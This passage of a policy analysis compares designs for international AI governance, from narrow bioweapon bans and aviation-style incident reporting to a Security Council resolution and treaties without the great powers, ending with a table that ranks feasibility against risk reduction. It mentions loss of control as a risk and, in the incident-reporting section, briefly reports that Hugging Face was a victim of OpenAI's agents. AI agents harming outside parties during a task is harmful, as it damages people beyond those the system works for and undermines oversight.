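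The bigger obstacle is in Washington. Belfield expected American regulation to develop from the Biden order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. An agency of allies would have to inspect American companies first, and the Trump administration distrusts supranational bodies even when allies run them. Domestic law could change sooner. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with government power to block those that posed unacceptable risks. The risks would be cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An allied agency could build on a law like that.

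If the United States joined but China did not, the agency would cover most of the world's AI computing power but not China, the second-largest developer, or its downloadable models. Members might also abandon burdensome safeguards if they thought China was catching up. If the United States stayed out, its allies would have almost nothing to inspect and would lose most of their leverage over chips.

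### Narrow bans

Under a narrow ban, governments would give up one use of AI that none of them says it wants. Amodei asked the Security Council to start with such agreements and suggested a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Stanciuc reported that he told members misuse and loss of control were too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would not require any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to change its declared policy, because all five already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would also add little, since the convention prohibits developing these weapons by any means, including AI. A new agreement would do more if it required governments to make developers test whether their models could help someone build such a weapon, and block that help if so. Anthropic says it tests all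 its models for dangerous biological capabilities, but this practice is voluntary and does not bind its competitors.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". The history of the Biological Weapons Convention partly supports this view. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme, which other governments suspected but could not prove. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets. In 2001 the United States refused to support a verification proposal that had taken years to negotiate.

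It was therefore a surprise when, in September 2025, Trump offered the General Assembly an AI verification system for the convention. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the offer "brilliant". Specialists were less enthusiastic, as the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and some doubt that anyone can verify the convention at all. None expected AI to solve the problem alone, though it could search public information for signs of a secret programme.

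Fluegel urged diplomats to treat the offer as a political opening. The United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for medical research and for the voluntary reports that members make about their own work. It could then present this help as an export of American technology rather than submission to an international body. The idea is shrewd, but it doesn't address the harder problem of verification. If an American AI system indicated that Russia was making weapons, Moscow would dismiss the result unless its own experts could examine the evidence.

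By December 2025 the administration had taken no further action. A year later Guterres told a working group in Geneva that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Any objection from a permanent member would probably be to inspections rather than to the ban itself. If China refused to make its developers test their models, terrorists could use a Chinese model instead. If Russia stayed out, the main loss would be a promise from a state that inherited the Soviet programme.

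### Testing standards and incident reports

Under a convention signed in Chicago in 1944, governments agree on civil aviation safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each country's own authority applies them, without a global inspectorate in every factory. A state that cannot meet a standard must tell the others. ICAO audits the national authorities, and a government can refuse to let in airlines from a country whose oversight is poor. As a result, the United Nations report notes, a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit.

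An AI organisation of this kind would certify countries and leave them to regulate their own companies. Belfield contrasts this with the agency he proposes, which would monitor companies and data centres directly. Under certification, inspectors would see fewer secrets and governments would keep more control, which both Washington and Moscow say they want.

Aviation also has a tested procedure for accidents. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation and must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. The same duty to notify would help with AI. A government that found a foreign model inside its network would tell the developer's country, which would tell anyone else at risk.

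Several speakers at the Security Council in September 2026 asked for parts of this. According to Xinhua, Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents, suggested that developers be required to share the full record of what an agent did. His proposal would be the most useful to other victims and the hardest for a developer to accept, since the record might reveal how its best system works.

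Bengio went further and called on governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would make passing a common test a condition for building or releasing a model. It would lose American support, since Trump's order on early access rules out mandatory licensing.

The United States opposes global AI standards even if they involve no licences, but it sees some value in coordinating on particular harms and has agreed to an incident channel with China. Incident reporting therefore has better prospects than testing. The organisation could start without every great power. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, long after Western airlines had begun flying safely. If the United States stayed out of an AI equivalent, its companies might still follow the standards to sell abroad, but other governments would hear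 about American accidents only when the US government chose to tell them.

The comparison has limits. The UN's experts noted an important one, that officials can easily tell an airliner from a fighter, but not a civilian AI model from a military one. Aviation standards also rest on decades of crash investigations, while nobody yet knows which tests would show that a frontier model is safe. An airline cannot carry passengers before its planes are certified, but a developer may use a dangerous model inside the company for months before offering it to a customer.

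### A Security Council resolution

The Security Council could order every state to pass laws against the misuse of AI, as it did for weapons of mass destruction with Resolution 1540. A new resolution might require governments to criminalise the use of AI to build biological weapons, make developers protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. If it passed, it would bind every UN member without needing ratification, so the US Senate would not have to vote on it.

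Each state would write and enforce its own laws, so the resolution would fit the American and Russian preference for national control. All five permanent members have also said they want to keep dangerous technology from terrorists. But the United States would probably object to any duty to regulate its developers, and Russia doubts that the Council should deal with AI at all. China could accept a text on terrorism more easily than one that let a Western majority define safe AI. Developing countries might complain, as some did in 2004, that fifteen governments were legislating for everyone.

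A permanent member cannot stay outside a resolution while the others go ahead, so the text will be only as strong as the most reluctant of the five will accept. The most likely version is a modest one that builds on Resolution 1540, which already covers private groups that seek biological weapons, whatever tools they use. The committee that monitors the resolution is due for a review before December 2027, and the five could use that review to add guidance on AI without a new resolution. This would help states with weak laws to catch criminals, but it would not oblige anyone to check whether an American or Chinese company could control its own systems.

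### Going ahead without the great powers

Governments that are tired of waiting sometimes cite the campaign against landmines as a precedent. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, could agree only on weak new limits. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. They negotiated the ban outside the UN, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for Korea, but 122 states signed on schedule.

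More than 160 countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including Britain and France but not the United States, China or Russia. Its members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. Behaviour also changed outside the treaty. The open trade in these mines almost stopped, and for many years the United States kept to much of the ban without joining. The treaty was not the only cause of these changes, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992.

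The gains have been fragile where a powerful neighbour stayed out of the treaty. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine mines in response. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began in a similar way, with 122 states voting for the text in July 2017. It took effect in January 2021 and had more than 70 parties by late 2025. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". All five permanent members of the Security Council have continued to modernise their arsenals, and China's has more than doubled. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies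 that make nuclear weapons. Supporters argue that a stigma takes decades to build, which may be true, but so far it has had no visible effect on the arsenals.

The two treaties differed mainly in who had the weapons. Dozens of countries made or laid landmines, so those that joined could save lives by destroying their own stocks and clearing their own fields. The parties to the nuclear ban had no warheads to destroy. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case because it is concentrated in the United States and China. A treaty among the other 191 UN members would mostly restrain countries that are not building the systems they fear.

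But countries outside the two leading powers have an advantage that the nuclear ban's supporters lacked, because American and Chinese developers want customers everywhere, while nobody sells warheads to the public. A large group of states could refuse to admit models that had failed an agreed test, and a developer might decide it would rather pass the test than lose the market. The European Union's AI Act already relies on developers wanting to keep access to its market. The threat would work best against products and have almost no effect on a model that a company or army kept for itself. Carrying it out would also hurt the countries that made it, since many have no good alternative to foreign AI.

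Autonomous weapons are a better candidate for the Ottawa method. Many countries can build a cheap drone that picks its own targets, so many would have something to give up by joining a treaty. In November 2026, seven governments tried to start negotiations in the same consensus forum that had failed on landmines. If the two further years of drafting produce no agreement, they could take the text outside that forum, as Canada did with landmines. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and Russia's neighbours would be the first to hesitate.

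### Feasibility against risk

The table ranks the six designs separately by ease of agreement and by how much they would reduce risk if they worked as intended. A rank of 1 means the easiest to agree on or the greatest reduction in risk. The ranks are judgements based on the permanent members' positions in late 2026, and neighbouring ranks could easily be swapped.

| Design | Political feasibility | Risk reduced | Main risk it addresses | Hardest consent to get |
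|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans | 1 | 6 | Deliberate use for the worst weapons | Any permanent member, if the ban includes inspections |
| Testing standards and incident reports | 2 | 4 | Accidents, and dangerous models that nobody has tested | United States, on common tests |
| Security Council resolution | 3 | 5 | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | United States and Russia |
| Agency of US allies | 4 | 2 | Unsafe development in most of the world's data centres | United States |
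| Two-tier bargain | 5 | 3 | Spread of frontier AI to more states and groups | China, and the permanent members in the lower tier |
| Universal inspection agency | 6 | 1 | Unsafe development anywhere, and the race itself | United States and China |

The two rankings are nearly opposite because the designs that reduce the most risk require inspectors inside American or Chinese laboratories. The rankings differ most on narrow bans and the universal agency. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council could sign a ban on AI-made biological weapons next year without changing anything in their laboratories. An agency that could inspect those laboratories would address the danger of a race, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to let it in.

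Two designs look like poor choices on either ranking. The two-tier bargain would be harder to negotiate than an agency of allies and would leave the leading laboratories unexamined. The Security Council resolution would probably be harder to pass than a reporting system and would do less about accidents, although it would bind more states.

The ranking also leaves out how each design could develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency started with few powers, but it had a staff, a budget and a technical task, and its members later gave it much stronger inspection powers. The Biological Weapons Convention imposed a complete ban without creating an inspectorate, and it still has no inspectors. An AI reporting system would employ people who investigate accidents and learn how frontier models fail, and an inspectorate would later need those people. That makes a reporting system a better first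 step than a narrow ban, even though the ban would be easier to sign.
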